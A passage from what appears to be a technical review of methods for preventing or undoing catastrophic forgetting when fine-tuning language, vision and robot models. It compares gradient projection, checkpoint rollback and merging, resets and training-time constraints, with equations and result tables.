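The stricter condition does have one advantage, which is that its guarantee holds for updates of any size. If every layer gives exactly the same output on an old example, the model's answer to that example can't change. JANUS has no such guarantee for large updates.

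In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) had already treated the weights as one long list, but during training, projecting each new gradient away from 200 stored ones per task. They trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Final accuracy on the first version was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for plain sequential training and 93.2% for joint training. The method worked less well with large learning rates because the stored gradients are accurate only near the weights where they were computed.

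### Why the average gradient isn't enough

If the base weights minimise the average loss on the old data, the gradient of that average is zero and gives no information about which changes are harmful. The separate gradients for each example can still show which weights matter. For instance, a model with a single weight $w$ might have losses $(w+1)^2$ and $(w-1)^2$ on two old examples. Their average, $w^2 + 1$, is lowest at $w = 0$, where the two gradients are 2 and −2 and cancel. Moving $w$ in either direction still raises the average loss, but only the separate gradients show that $w$ matters.

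Zheng, Tao and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on maths. Its average score on three knowledge tests was 71.3% of the base model's. Projecting away the average gradient left it at 70.8%, while using the 256 separate gradients raised it to 111.6%.

This result also shows that the first-order argument can't fully explain why JANUS works. At a minimum of the average loss, every small update leaves that loss unchanged to first order, so forgetting must come from curvature. The researchers argue that JANUS works because the separate gradients approximate the curvature of a related loss, which penalises any increase or decrease in an individual example's loss.

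*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that curvature matters. First-order estimates captured little of the measured forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. Estimates that included curvature captured much more, especially early in training. Nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most sharply. The experiments mostly used small image networks, but a similar concentration in language models would help explain how 256 directions out of millions could make such a difference.

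Some old examples may contribute little useful information. As Farajtabar and colleagues point out, the loss gradient is close to zero when a model already fits an example very well. They use the gradient of the model's output instead, to avoid this problem. JANUS uses loss gradients, so the knowledge that the base model is surest of may be the hardest to protect. (The projection ignores a gradient's length, which should help unless the gradient is so small that rounding errors distort its direction.)

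### Advancing in checked steps

One projection is often not enough, because the gradients change as the weights move. Suppose an old example has the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so all points at the same distance from the origin have the same loss. The base model is at (1, 0), with a loss of 1, and the fine-tuned model is at (0, 1.2), with a loss of 1.44.

The update is (−1, 1.2), and the gradient at the base model is (2, 0). Projecting once removes the change to the first weight and leaves (0, 1.2), which puts the repaired model at (1, 1.2). Its old loss is 2.44, which is higher than after fine-tuning. If the model instead moved in very small steps and recomputed the gradient each time, it would follow the circle to (0, 1), the closest point to the fine-tuned weights where the old loss is still 1.

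JANUS approximates this path. It goes back to the base weights and then advances towards the fine-tuned ones:

1. Compute the old examples' gradients at the current weights.
2. Take the remaining distance to the fine-tuned weights and remove the parts that lie along those gradients.
3. Try the whole projected step, and compute the gradients again at the new point.
4. Compare the directions of the old and new gradients. If their average similarity is below 0.95, where 1 means unchanged, shorten the step to 70% of its length and try again.
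5. Accept the step and repeat from the beginning. Stop once the model has taken a whole projected step without shortening it.

The similarity is the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. Each accepted step can still drift a little from the path of constant loss, and these errors can add up.

The checks made a large difference. For the LLaMA-2 maths model, a single projection raised the relative knowledge score from 71.3% to 91.7%, while the checked steps raised it to 111.6%. When all the weights had been fine-tuned, a single projection raised the score from 40.0% to 57.6%, while the checked steps raised it to 85.6%.

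Storing 256 full gradients for this model would take about 3.4 terabytes, at two bytes per number. JANUS instead stores each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and calculates everything it needs from them. After compression, these take less than 40 gigabytes, and the whole repair took about 24 minutes on one GPU.

### What 256 questions recovered

The old examples came from NQ open, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Two other sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and WebQS, served as further tests of old knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after maths training. The LLaMA-2-7b model was trained with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA with a different starting point, and the LLaMA-3-8b model with ordinary LoRA. The figures for the fine-tuned and repaired models are averages over three runs.

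| Model and test | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | After JANUS (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, TriviaQA | 52.5 | 41.6 | 47.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2, NQ open | 19.0 | 3.3 | 16.1 | 81 |
| LLaMA-2, WebQS | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 | no loss |
| LLaMA-3, TriviaQA | 61.7 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 55 |
| LLaMA-3, NQ open | 21.9 | 7.9 | 20.5 | 90 |
| LLaMA-3, WebQS | 9.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 49 |

For LLaMA-2, average knowledge rose from 67.6% to 106.2% of the base model's, but the model didn't recover everything it had lost. TriviaQA reached only 90% of its base score and NQ open 85%. The average passed 100% because WebQS rose to 144%. The base model had answered so few WebQS questions correctly that a gain of 2.5 points counts as a 44% improvement. The sum of the raw scores rose from 66% to 93% of the base model's.

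The extra correct answers on WebQS are also unlikely to be recovered knowledge, since maths training hadn't lowered that score. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to give answers in a form that the test accepts, though the experiments don't establish this. In LLaMA-3, all three scores stayed below the base model's, with an average of 87%.

LLaMA-2 lost little performance on the new task, maths. Its score fell from 51.7% to 51.2% on grade-school maths and from 7.4% to 7.3% on a harder test. As a percentage of the performance of a model with all its weights fine-tuned, its average maths performance fell from 72.6% to 71.5%. LLaMA-3's maths scores changed even less.

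JANUS did more harm to instruction following. When all of LLaMA-2's weights had been trained for this task, the repair lowered the model's rating on a conversation benchmark from 4.56 to 3.71, a loss of 19%. These ratings vary considerably between runs, but the rating also fell after the repair when the model had been trained with PiSSA or LoRA.

### How much depends on the sample?

In both models, the repair worked best on NQ open, the source of the old examples. Zheng, Tao and colleagues repeated the repair on a fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 maths model with questions from each of the other sets. The NQ open score after repair was 10.0% with NQ open questions, 5.2% with TriviaQA questions and 2.3% with WebQS questions. But resemblance to the test isn't all that makes a sample good. Judging from the reported averages, the TriviaQA score was about 36% whether the sample came from TriviaQA or NQ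 open. The WebQS score was higher with NQ open questions (7.9%) than with WebQS questions (6.0%).

The knowledge score also depended on the size of the sample. It averaged 86% of the base model's score with 256 old examples and 63% with 64, while maths performance was about the same. There was no sign of a plateau, so a larger sample might work better still.

All three tests measure short factual answers, so they don't show whether a sample of factual questions would also protect coding, long conversations or refusals. A developer who wanted to keep these would probably need examples of each. Every model also went through only one round of fine-tuning. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that methods which project during training leave less and less room for later tasks and struggle when different tasks have similar inputs.

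The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither the main results nor the appendices include a comparison between JANUS and a uniform rollback. JANUS did better than CorDA and LoRA-Null, two training methods that also use NQ open. On LLaMA-2 maths, those methods kept about 80% of the base model's average knowledge score and reached 58% to 61% of full fine-tuning's maths performance. But a uniform rollback could have been competitive. In *A Deafening Silence*, keeping half of the update in a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model trained on maths reversed all of the forgetting and lost 24% of the new learning. That is a larger loss than JANUS had, but the models and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

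There is also no replay baseline. A developer with 256 old questions could mix them into the training data, as the robot experiments did successfully, or briefly retrain the model on them afterwards. JANUS is still useful when fine-tuning is already finished, and it can target a chosen ability. Abro and Tahir's repair can't do that, though it needs only the two checkpoints. But it isn't yet clear whether projecting an update makes better use of old examples than training on them.

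### Correcting the output instead of the weights

HyperRepair, the gated side network by Tang and colleagues, uses far more old data than JANUS. The side network is about 0.13% of the size of the main model. It reads the model's internal features and calculates a correction $c$ to the final ones:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,c.$$

Here $h$ is the model's final feature vector, and $\lambda(x)$ is the gate, which ranges from 0 to 1 and should be near 0 when the prompt $x$ comes from the new domain. Keeping the gate fully open raised general scores further but hurt performance in the new domain.

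A second network measures how each fine-tuned model's features differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts, then generates the side network's weights, all in under a minute. This let HyperRepair reach 93.4% of the base model's general ability and keep 99.5% of domain performance in domains it hadn't trained on.

Preparing the system takes much more than 150 prompts. Its training used the nine other fine-tuned models, unlabelled prompts from their domains, and about 71,000 labelled examples of general tasks. Most of the labelled examples came from the training sets of the 15 benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used to measure recovery. The side network could therefore have learned those tasks from these examples, without restoring anything the model had lost.

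Some of the scores suggest that the repair did more than restore lost performance. One Qwen model scored 51.4% on a science test before fine-tuning, 59.9% after it and 70.4% after the repair, so it had no loss to recover on that test. The repaired Llama models, by contrast, reached only about half of the base model's scores in maths and programming.

Another experiment suggests that much of the correction is general. The full system raised the Qwen models' average general score from about 54% to 61%. When every model got the same side network, with no adjustment for how fine-tuning had changed each model, that average fell by only 2.2 points, so a shared correction accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

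HyperRepair could make sense for a developer who fine-tunes the same base model for many purposes, since it has to be trained only once. JANUS requires much less data and produces an ordinary set of weights, with nothing extra to run. HyperRepair's gate also has to estimate how much correction each prompt needs, which could be difficult for a medical question that also requires arithmetic.

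## What does rollback do over a long sequence of tasks?

A rollback after every task can protect the early tasks or erase them, depending on which checkpoint it moves the weights towards. If each rollback moves the weights halfway back, five rollbacks towards the base model would leave about 3% of the first task's update, while five towards the previous merged model would leave 50%. There is little evidence from real task sequences. One method that rolls the model back *during* training performed almost as well as replay on some pairs of language tasks. In robot models that already forgot very little, repeated rollback mostly reduced learning.

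### Which checkpoint should a rollback aim at?

Let $u_t$ be the change that training on task $t$ makes to the weights, and suppose that a uniform rollback with retained share α follows every task. If each rollback aims at the base model, the merged weights after task $t$ are

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_{t-1} + u_t - \theta_0).$$

Each round shrinks everything the model has learned so far, so the first task's update shrinks by a factor of α every time. After $T$ tasks, a share of $\alpha^T$ remains. If each rollback instead aims at the previous merged model, it shrinks only the newest update:

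$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,u_t.$$

The first task's update then shrinks once, to a share of α, and later rollbacks leave it alone. With α = 0.5 and five tasks, these shares of each update remain:

| Target of each rollback | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) | Task 4 (%) | Task 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 6 | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| Previous merged model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

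A developer rolling back toward the base model would need an α of about 0.87 to keep half of task 1's update, and that α would undo only 13% of the newest update.

This arithmetic assumes that later updates neither repair nor damage earlier ones. In practice, a second maths dataset can reinforce what the first one taught, and an unrelated task can overwrite it. The arithmetic also assumes that a rollback doesn't change what the model learns next. If that were true, rolling back towards the previous model after each of five tasks would give the same weights as training on all five and rolling back once at the end. Any advantage of repeated rollback over a single rollback must therefore come from its effect on later training.

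Rolling back towards the previous model also preserves less of the base model's general abilities than rolling back towards the base model. Suppose all the updates are equally large and at right angles to one another. With α = 0.5, the model is as far from the base model after four tasks as after one full update, and it keeps moving away. Rolling back towards the base model would keep that distance below 58% of one full update, however long the sequence.

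### A rollback after every task

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, aim at the previous merged model. Their method, RETAIN, fine-tunes a robot model on a new task and then sets

$$\tilde\theta_n = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_{n-1} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft},n},$$

where $\tilde\theta_{n-1}$ is the merged model from the previous task and $\theta_{\text{ft},n}$ is the model just after fine-tuning. Training on the next task starts from the merged weights.

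On a real robot arm, the model learned to put dishes in a drying rack from about 100 demonstrations, then to wipe a whiteboard from about 50. RETAIN did better on both tasks than fine-tuning on a mixture of new demonstrations and pre-training data. Replaying the dish demonstrations would have been a harder baseline to beat, because that mixture protects general abilities more directly than it protects the first new task.

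Two tasks are too few to show what happens over a long sequence, but another experiment suggests how badly $\alpha^T$ could turn out. On single tasks in simulation, merged models that were too close to the pre-trained one almost never succeeded at the new task. A skill with only 3% of its update left would probably be gone. (In the same simulated tasks, rolling back only the language-model part of the network worked about as well as rolling back all of it.)

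Hu and colleagues tested RETAIN in their study of robot models that learn from their own attempts, where plain sequential training caused almost no forgetting. They used α = 0.5 and sequences of five tasks. The table gives the average success at the end of the sequence and the average drop in success on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

| Task set | Success before training (%) | Success, plain (%) | Success, RETAIN (%) | Drop, plain (points) | Drop, RETAIN (points) |
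|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libero-spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| libero-object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 76.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| libero-long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | 86.2 | −2.4 | 1.6 |

RETAIN didn't clearly reduce forgetting on any of the three sets, and forgetting was worse on the long tasks. It kept only 37% to 56% of the improvement from plain training, whereas a parabola with its minimum at the end of training would give 75%. One likely reason is that training stopped too early, since extra episodes on the weakest tasks raised success further.

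When a model forgets this little, rollback loses part of the new skill and restores almost nothing. This is consistent with the result on the real robot, because Yadav and colleagues used supervised training on a small number of demonstrations, which is much more likely to cause forgetting. Hu and colleagues didn't test RETAIN with supervised training, where it could have restored far more.

### Rolling back during training

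Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, roll the model back several times while it is still learning the new task. In their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging, training runs as usual but stops at regular intervals to replace the current weights θ with

$$\beta\,\theta_o + (1-\beta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_o$ is the final merged model from the previous task. Training then continues from the averaged weights. With the usual β = 0.5, each merge is a uniform rollback that keeps half of the change so far. The method always merges once more at the end, so a single merge is the same as an ordinary rollback.

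Merging more often undoes more of the update. Suppose that training makes the same change in every interval. The last merge halves the change from the final interval, while the change from the interval before it has been through two merges, and so on. With $m$ evenly spaced merges, the share left is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{2^m}\right)=\frac{1-2^{-m}}{m}.$$

This simple calculation agrees well with the distances Kleiman and colleagues measured in Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, which they trained on maths and then law.

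| Merges during law training | Predicted share of the law update left (%) | Measured distance from the maths model (% of distance without merging) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 38 | 39 |
| 4 | 23 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |

Repeated merging is therefore partly just a stronger rollback, but it also has some further benefit. A single rollback that kept a quarter of the law update makes for a fairer comparison, because it left Pythia about as far from the maths model as four merges did. After that rollback, Pythia scored 27% on maths and 42% on a test about court rulings, compared with 31% and 67% after four merges.

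The earlier example with two weights suggests why. The old task needs the first weight to be 1, and the new task needs the second to be 1. Training on the new task moves the model from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a rollback with α = 0.5 then gives (0.5, 0.5). More training returns the second weight to 1 and leaves the first at 0.5, as long as whatever disturbed the first weight before doesn't do so again. A second rollback then gives (0.75, 0.5). A single rollback with α = 0.25 would give (0.75, 0.25), which is just as good for the old task but worse for the new one.

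### How does it compare with replay?

Kleiman and colleagues ran the same maths-then-law sequence on three models. Each law score below is the average of three tests. With replay, 10% of the examples in the law stage were old maths examples.

| Method | Pythia, maths (%) | Pythia, law (%) | Llama 2 7B, maths (%) | Llama 2 7B, law (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
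| Maths training only | 38 | 51 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 38 |
| Plain sequential | 0 | 77 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 88 |
| One rollback at the end | 5 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 1 | 87 |
| Four merges | 31 | 68 | 46 | 54 | 35 | 87 |
| Replay | 33 | 73 | 49 | 52 | 51 | 89 |
| Joint training | 40 | 74 | 54 | 70 | 59 | 90 |

Four merges preserved far more maths ability than one rollback at the end. Replay preserved somewhat more than merging in all three models, and clearly more in Qwen. However, merging has the advantage of needing an old checkpoint instead of old data.

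The drop in performance on the new task varied. Qwen lost almost nothing on law, but Llama's average fell from 81% to 54%, mostly because its score on spotting unfair terms of service dropped from 86% to 13%. That score was just as low with replay, so rollback isn't the only possible cause.

All three models scored 0% on the maths test before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the scores depend partly on giving the answer in the expected format. Some of what merging preserved may therefore be the ability to use that format rather than mathematical ability.

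Programming gave much weaker results. When Pythia learned maths and then code, four merges left it at 35% on maths and 3.8% on code. The base model had scored 7.4% on code and plain sequential training reached 13%, so merging removed the whole gain. One rollback at the end did slightly better on code, at 6%, and nearly as well on maths. Neither method was clearly better when Llama 2 learned code first and maths second. Four merges gave 22% on code and 36% on maths, while one rollback gave 18% and 49%.

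The longest language sequence had three tasks, all with Pythia. Here "law" means only the test about court rulings.

| Task order and method | Maths (%) | Law (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, law, code: plain sequential | 1 | 30 | 14 |
| Maths, law, code: four merges per stage | 39 | 57 | 6 |
| Maths, law, code: replay | 30 | 69 | 15 |
| Maths, code, law: plain sequential | 0 | 73 | 0 |
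| Maths, code, law: four merges per stage | 30 | 68 | 0.1 |
| Maths, code, law: replay | 30 | 75 | 3 |

Merging protected the first task well in both orders, but the model ended with little programming ability. In the second order, merging had left the code score very low before law training began, so later rollbacks had little programming ability to preserve.

The only test on a long sequence used image models. Kleiman and colleagues split two sets of photographs into 20 tasks of about five categories each. Average accuracy at the end was similar to that of replay with 5% to 10% old data, and higher than with one rollback per task. The best schedule merged once after 96% or 98% of the training steps and again at the end, which was very different from the best schedule for language. The models needed most of each run to learn the new categories, so earlier merges interfered with learning.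 A developer would therefore have to search for a good schedule.

### Is repeated merging just a penalty on moving the weights?

Merging after *every* training step would be equivalent to a familiar penalty. Suppose that training adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_o\|^2$ to the new loss $L$, to discourage the weights from moving away from the old model. With learning rate η, one step gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\,\theta_o - \eta\nabla L.$$

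An ordinary step with learning rate $a$, followed by a merge, gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_o - (1-\beta)\,a\nabla L.$$

Merging after every step is identical to the penalty if $\beta=\eta\lambda$ and $a=\eta/(1-\eta\lambda)$. Merging a few times per task only resembles the penalty, but it takes less compute because it doesn't use the old weights at every step.

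Kleiman and colleagues compared the methods on a small network that learned to recognise even digits and then odd ones. With well-chosen settings, merging gave a better trade-off than both this penalty and *elastic weight consolidation*, which puts a heavier penalty on changing weights that mattered for the old task. They didn't repeat the comparison on language models, so the evidence that merging outperforms penalties comes from a very easy test.

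### Pruning from one task to the next

Selective rollback could interfere less with earlier tasks if each new update changed only a few weights. Huang and colleagues tested their forgetting-aware pruning with Llama3-8B on two pairs of tasks. Both pairs began with RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, on which the model scored 89.0% after training.

| Second task | RTE afterwards, no pruning (%) | RTE afterwards, pruned (%) | Second task, no pruning (%) | Second task, pruned (%) |
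|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA (question answering) | 65.2 | 87.8 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 71.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

Pruning reversed about 95% of the loss in both cases and lowered the score on the second task by less than one point. The base model had scored 81.9% on RTE, so the pruned models must have kept some of what they learned in the first round of training. But that training had added only 7.1 points, which makes this an easier test than protecting a skill the base model lacked.

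It is unclear how well partial rollback would work over more tasks. Suppose each pruning kept a random 10% of the newest changes and reset the other weights to their values after the previous task. About 66% (0.9⁴) of the weights changed by the first task would then remain untouched after four later tasks, and only 14% after 19. In practice, the changes from different tasks would probably overlap more, since the pruning rule repeatedly favours weights that were already large.

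### Features that only joint training finds

Even a rollback that reversed all forgetting might not match joint training. Hess and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, first to tell odd from even in clean images, then to tell small from large in noisy ones. The final test, telling odd from even digits in noisy images, combined elements of both tasks. Joint training did better on it than a classifier that could use the features from both stages of sequential training and so had lost nothing to forgetting.

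They found the same gap with ordinary photographs, which they divided at random into four parts. In each case, they trained a new classifier on the network's features.

| Features from | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The final sequential model | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Saved copies from all four stages | 70.4 | 80.6 |
| A model trained at each stage on all the data so far | 74.3 | 82.8 |

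The gap shrank by 60% on CIFAR-100 and by about half on ImageNet-100 when every old feature was kept. Replay can close more of the gap because it mixes examples from different stages. With 30% of the earlier images stored, replay reached 81.3% on ImageNet-100, slightly more than the saved copies did.

Averaging the weights of two checkpoints can produce features that neither one has, and the averaged model sometimes outperforms both. But rollback doesn't search for features that are useful to several tasks. It is uncertain how much this matters for fine-tuning. Hess and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and they expect forgetting to matter more than this when a pre-trained model needs only small changes. Hu and colleagues' robot models are consistent with that expectation, since they caught up with joint training after some extra training.

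### Resets that restore the ability to learn

Over a long sequence, a model may also become worse at learning anything new. Rolling back towards the previous merged model is unlikely to help much, because that model has been through nearly all the same training. Returning to a much older checkpoint might help, but would remove more of what the model has learned since.

Researchers therefore study resets that don't aim at a checkpoint from the same run. A full reset replaces the weights with random ones. *Shrink and perturb* moves them part of the way towards random values. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, instead look for weights that are easy to train but as close as possible to the current ones. For each weight matrix $W$, they solve

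$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W-\widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde W^\top\widetilde W = I,$$

where the first expression is the sum of squared changes to the weights. The solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. It gives all of the matrix's components a strength of 1 and leaves their directions alone. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\ \text{becomes}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

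When directions differ greatly in strength, some can become too sensitive to changes and others can go almost unused. Han and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, making the strengths more even limits how sharply the loss can curve and how inactive any one neuron can become.

One test of FIRE used a language model with about 100 million weights, trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of that text and other web pages. FIRE led to a lower loss than shrink and perturb or no reset, even after overly long initial training. A full reset did worse than no reset because it erased too much useful knowledge. When image networks received more data in ten stages, a full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy each time, while FIRE caused little or none.

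FIRE can't replace rollback as a remedy for forgetting. Han and colleagues assume that the old data remain available, so the model can relearn whatever the reset damages. They leave larger language models and fine-tuning to future work.

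## Is it better to prevent forgetting than to undo it?

Preventing forgetting can be better than undoing it, but often by less than the usual comparisons suggest. In two recent experiments, a uniform rollback after training did about as well as protection during training when compared at the same amount of forgetting. Prevention was clearly better in another case, where training had caused a kind of drift that later edits could hardly repair.

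### Comparing whole frontiers

Most prevention methods have a setting that controls how strongly they protect old abilities, just as a rollback has α. A protected model will probably have forgotten less than an ordinary model rolled back to α = 0.9, and learned more than one rolled back to α = 0.3. Neither result shows that prevention is better, because the models being compared strike different balances between learning and forgetting. A badly chosen protection setting can make rollback look good in the same way.

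A fair comparison of prevention and rollback requires varying each method's main setting, plotting both trade-off frontiers, and comparing learning at equal forgetting or forgetting at equal learning. The point where the two methods match exactly usually falls between two tested values of α, so researchers estimate it from the neighbouring points.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* compares training methods in this way, varying the learning rate for full fine-tuning and the rank and other settings for LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) varies the strength of a penalty on LoRA updates, and its frontier is above the other methods' almost everywhere. The most protective setting kept accuracy on the old tasks at 65.9%, compared with 60.9% for the baseline.

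### A constraint during training against a rollback afterwards

Zhang, Ren and colleagues included rollback in such a test in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026). Like JANUS, their method removes the parts of an update that would affect old examples, but does so after every training step. They applied it to the feed-forward units of OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and about 96% of them output zero on a given token. The method therefore protects each unit only on old tokens that activate it, up to a chosen limit.

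They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. The results below are for a limit of 128 old tokens per unit, with losses measured in nats (based on natural logarithms).

| Model | Rise in old loss | Fall in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.268 | 0.588 |
| Constraint during training | 0.024 | 0.621 |
| Ordinary, rolled back to the same forgetting | 0.024 | about 0.613 |
| Ordinary, rolled back to zero forgetting | 0 | 0.590 |
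| Constraint, then rolled back to zero forgetting | 0 | 0.626 |

At the end of training, the constrained model had forgotten 91% less than the ordinary model and learned more. But rolling the ordinary model back to the same level of forgetting shrank the gap to just 0.008 nats. With a limit of 64 tokens per unit, the difference was 0.006 nats, and another projection method was ahead by 0.023 nats. Each average comes from only three runs, and the p-values for these comparisons ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, so these differences could all be due to chance.

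The result is more consistent at zero forgetting. In all three runs of every constrained method, constrained models that were also rolled back learned 0.027 to 0.043 nats more than ordinary models that were only rolled back. Removing the last 0.024 of forgetting from the ordinary model also removed about 0.023 of its learning, so the advantage of prevention depends heavily on how much forgetting a developer will accept.

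This was a small test, with about 65,000 tokens of new text and training limited to one matrix in each feed-forward block. Zhang and colleagues also took the rollback results from the same text they used for evaluation. This is fine for comparing frontiers but doesn't show how well a developer could choose α in advance.

### Keeping the outputs close to the old ones

Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, studied a model that finds videos from written descriptions. It turns each video and each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the closest match. They wanted the model to distinguish actions by their direction, such as pushing a cup from pulling it. Ordinary training made it better at this but worse at general searches.

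Their remedy adds a *keep loss* to training,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = 1-\cos(x,\,x^0),$$

where $x$ is the new embedding of a video and $x^0$ is the base model's embedding of the same video. The loss is zero when the two point in the same direction. A similar term applies to the descriptions. The full method also has a *pair loss*, which helps the model tell a clip from its reversed copy.

The table gives the percentage of searches that put the right video first. In the harder test, the collection also contains a reversed copy of every clip.

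| Model | General searches (%) | With reversed copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| Ordinary training, α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| Keep loss only | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Keep loss and pair loss | 58.4 | 63.2 |

The full method beats the rolled-back ordinary model on the harder test, but that lead could come from the pair loss, which teaches the new skill rather than protecting against forgetting. So Oyama and colleagues also trained a model with the pair loss but without the keep loss, then rolled it back. At the same general score, it came within 1 point of the full method on four tests of direction and was 3.3 points ahead on a fifth, a difference well within the uncertainty.

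The keep loss alone did slightly worse than the rolled-back ordinary model on both scores in the table. A weaker keep loss did better than rollback on some of the other direction tests, so neither method has a clear advantage.

Both methods probably work by keeping the model's outputs close to the old ones. Across 28 variants, the general score correlated at 0.92 with how close the new video embeddings were to the base model's. The keep loss moved the LoRA weights about as far as ordinary training did, but in a different direction, so keeping old abilities does not require a small change to the weights.

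The keep loss achieves this in one training run, without a search for α, but it has its own strength setting. The researchers chose both the strength and α using the test data. The strength didn't need to be very precise, since every value they tried from 3 upwards kept the general score within 0.7 points of the base model's. Still, trying another strength requires a new training run, not just a new evaluation as with α.

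### When a late repair fails

The clearest case for prevention comes from *A Deafening Silence*, which traced forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. If a developer trains an English model on Korean text, most English words are never the right next token. Each output embedding $w_t$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h,$$

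where $h$ is the model's final feature vector, $p_t$ is the probability it gives to token $t$, and the bracketed term is 1 when $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. A token that is never correct has the gradient $p_t h$ every time. Training keeps pushing its embedding away from $h$, and nothing pulls it back.

These pushes are tiny because the model already gives such tokens very low probabilities. But Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size:

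$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here η is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is the running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the gradient's typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. A tiny gradient can still produce a nearly full-sized step if it is constant. For example, if a weight's gradient is $5\times10^{-8}$ at every step, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both $5\times10^{-8}$, and the weight moves by 83% of η each time.

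The remedy is to raise ε to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only. The same weight then moves by about 0.05% of η, while weights with much larger gradients still learn. Freezing the embeddings of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data works about as well, which supports the idea that their drift is the problem.

In seven combinations of model and settings, with models of 0.4 to 12 billion weights trained on Korean, the change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. The models learned Korean as well as before, or slightly better. (One of them was less reliable. In two of its six runs, the change prevented little forgetting and the model also learned less.)

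The benefit is much smaller when the new data use familiar words. After training on English instructions, the same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. A developer can estimate the risk beforehand by counting how many tokens in typical old text are rare in the new data.

Late edits to these embeddings recovered less than 5% of the loss. To find out why, the researchers split the drift of the unused tokens into a shared direction and a remainder that differed from token to token. Removing the shared direction barely changed the forgetting, but it made the models worse at Korean. This part of the drift lowers the scores of unused tokens together, which presumably leaves more probability for Korean ones. Removing the remainder made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, so this part seems to contain adjustments that protect the old predictions from the drift.

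An edit that removes part of the drift can therefore break the adjustments that compensate for it. It is less clear whether the rest of the network also adapts, because a test for this fell short of a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A uniform rollback does better because it shrinks the drift and the adjustments together, but it still loses some of the new learning. In a Qwen model trained on Korean, the change to ε prevented 72% of the forgetting without reducing new learning. Matching that with a uniform rollback would take an α of about 0.57 and probably lose a fifth or more of the new learning, so prevention is much better here at equal forgetting.

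### A small rollback in every step

The idea of rolling back during training also has a history in vision models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Learning, One Step Review*, proposed OLOR, which moves the weights slightly back towards the base model after every training step. With a gradient $g$, the update is

$$\theta_t = (1-\lambda)(\theta_{t-1}-\eta g)+\lambda\theta_0.$$

With λ = 0.01, each step moves the weights 1% of the way back to the base model. Ignoring later training on the same weight, a change shrinks to about 37% of its original size after 100 more steps. OLOR uses a larger λ in the early layers and usually none in the last layer.

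OLOR is the same as merging with the base model after every step, so for plain gradient descent it amounts to a penalty on distance from the base weights with an adjusted learning rate. At the same learning rate, however, OLOR and the penalty can pull a weight in opposite directions. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 now, and the next training step alone would take it to 0.40. With λ = 0.1, the usual penalty is based on the weight before the step, 0.60, so it lowers the result to 0.39. OLOR's pull is based on the weight after the step, 0.40, so it raises the result to 0.41.

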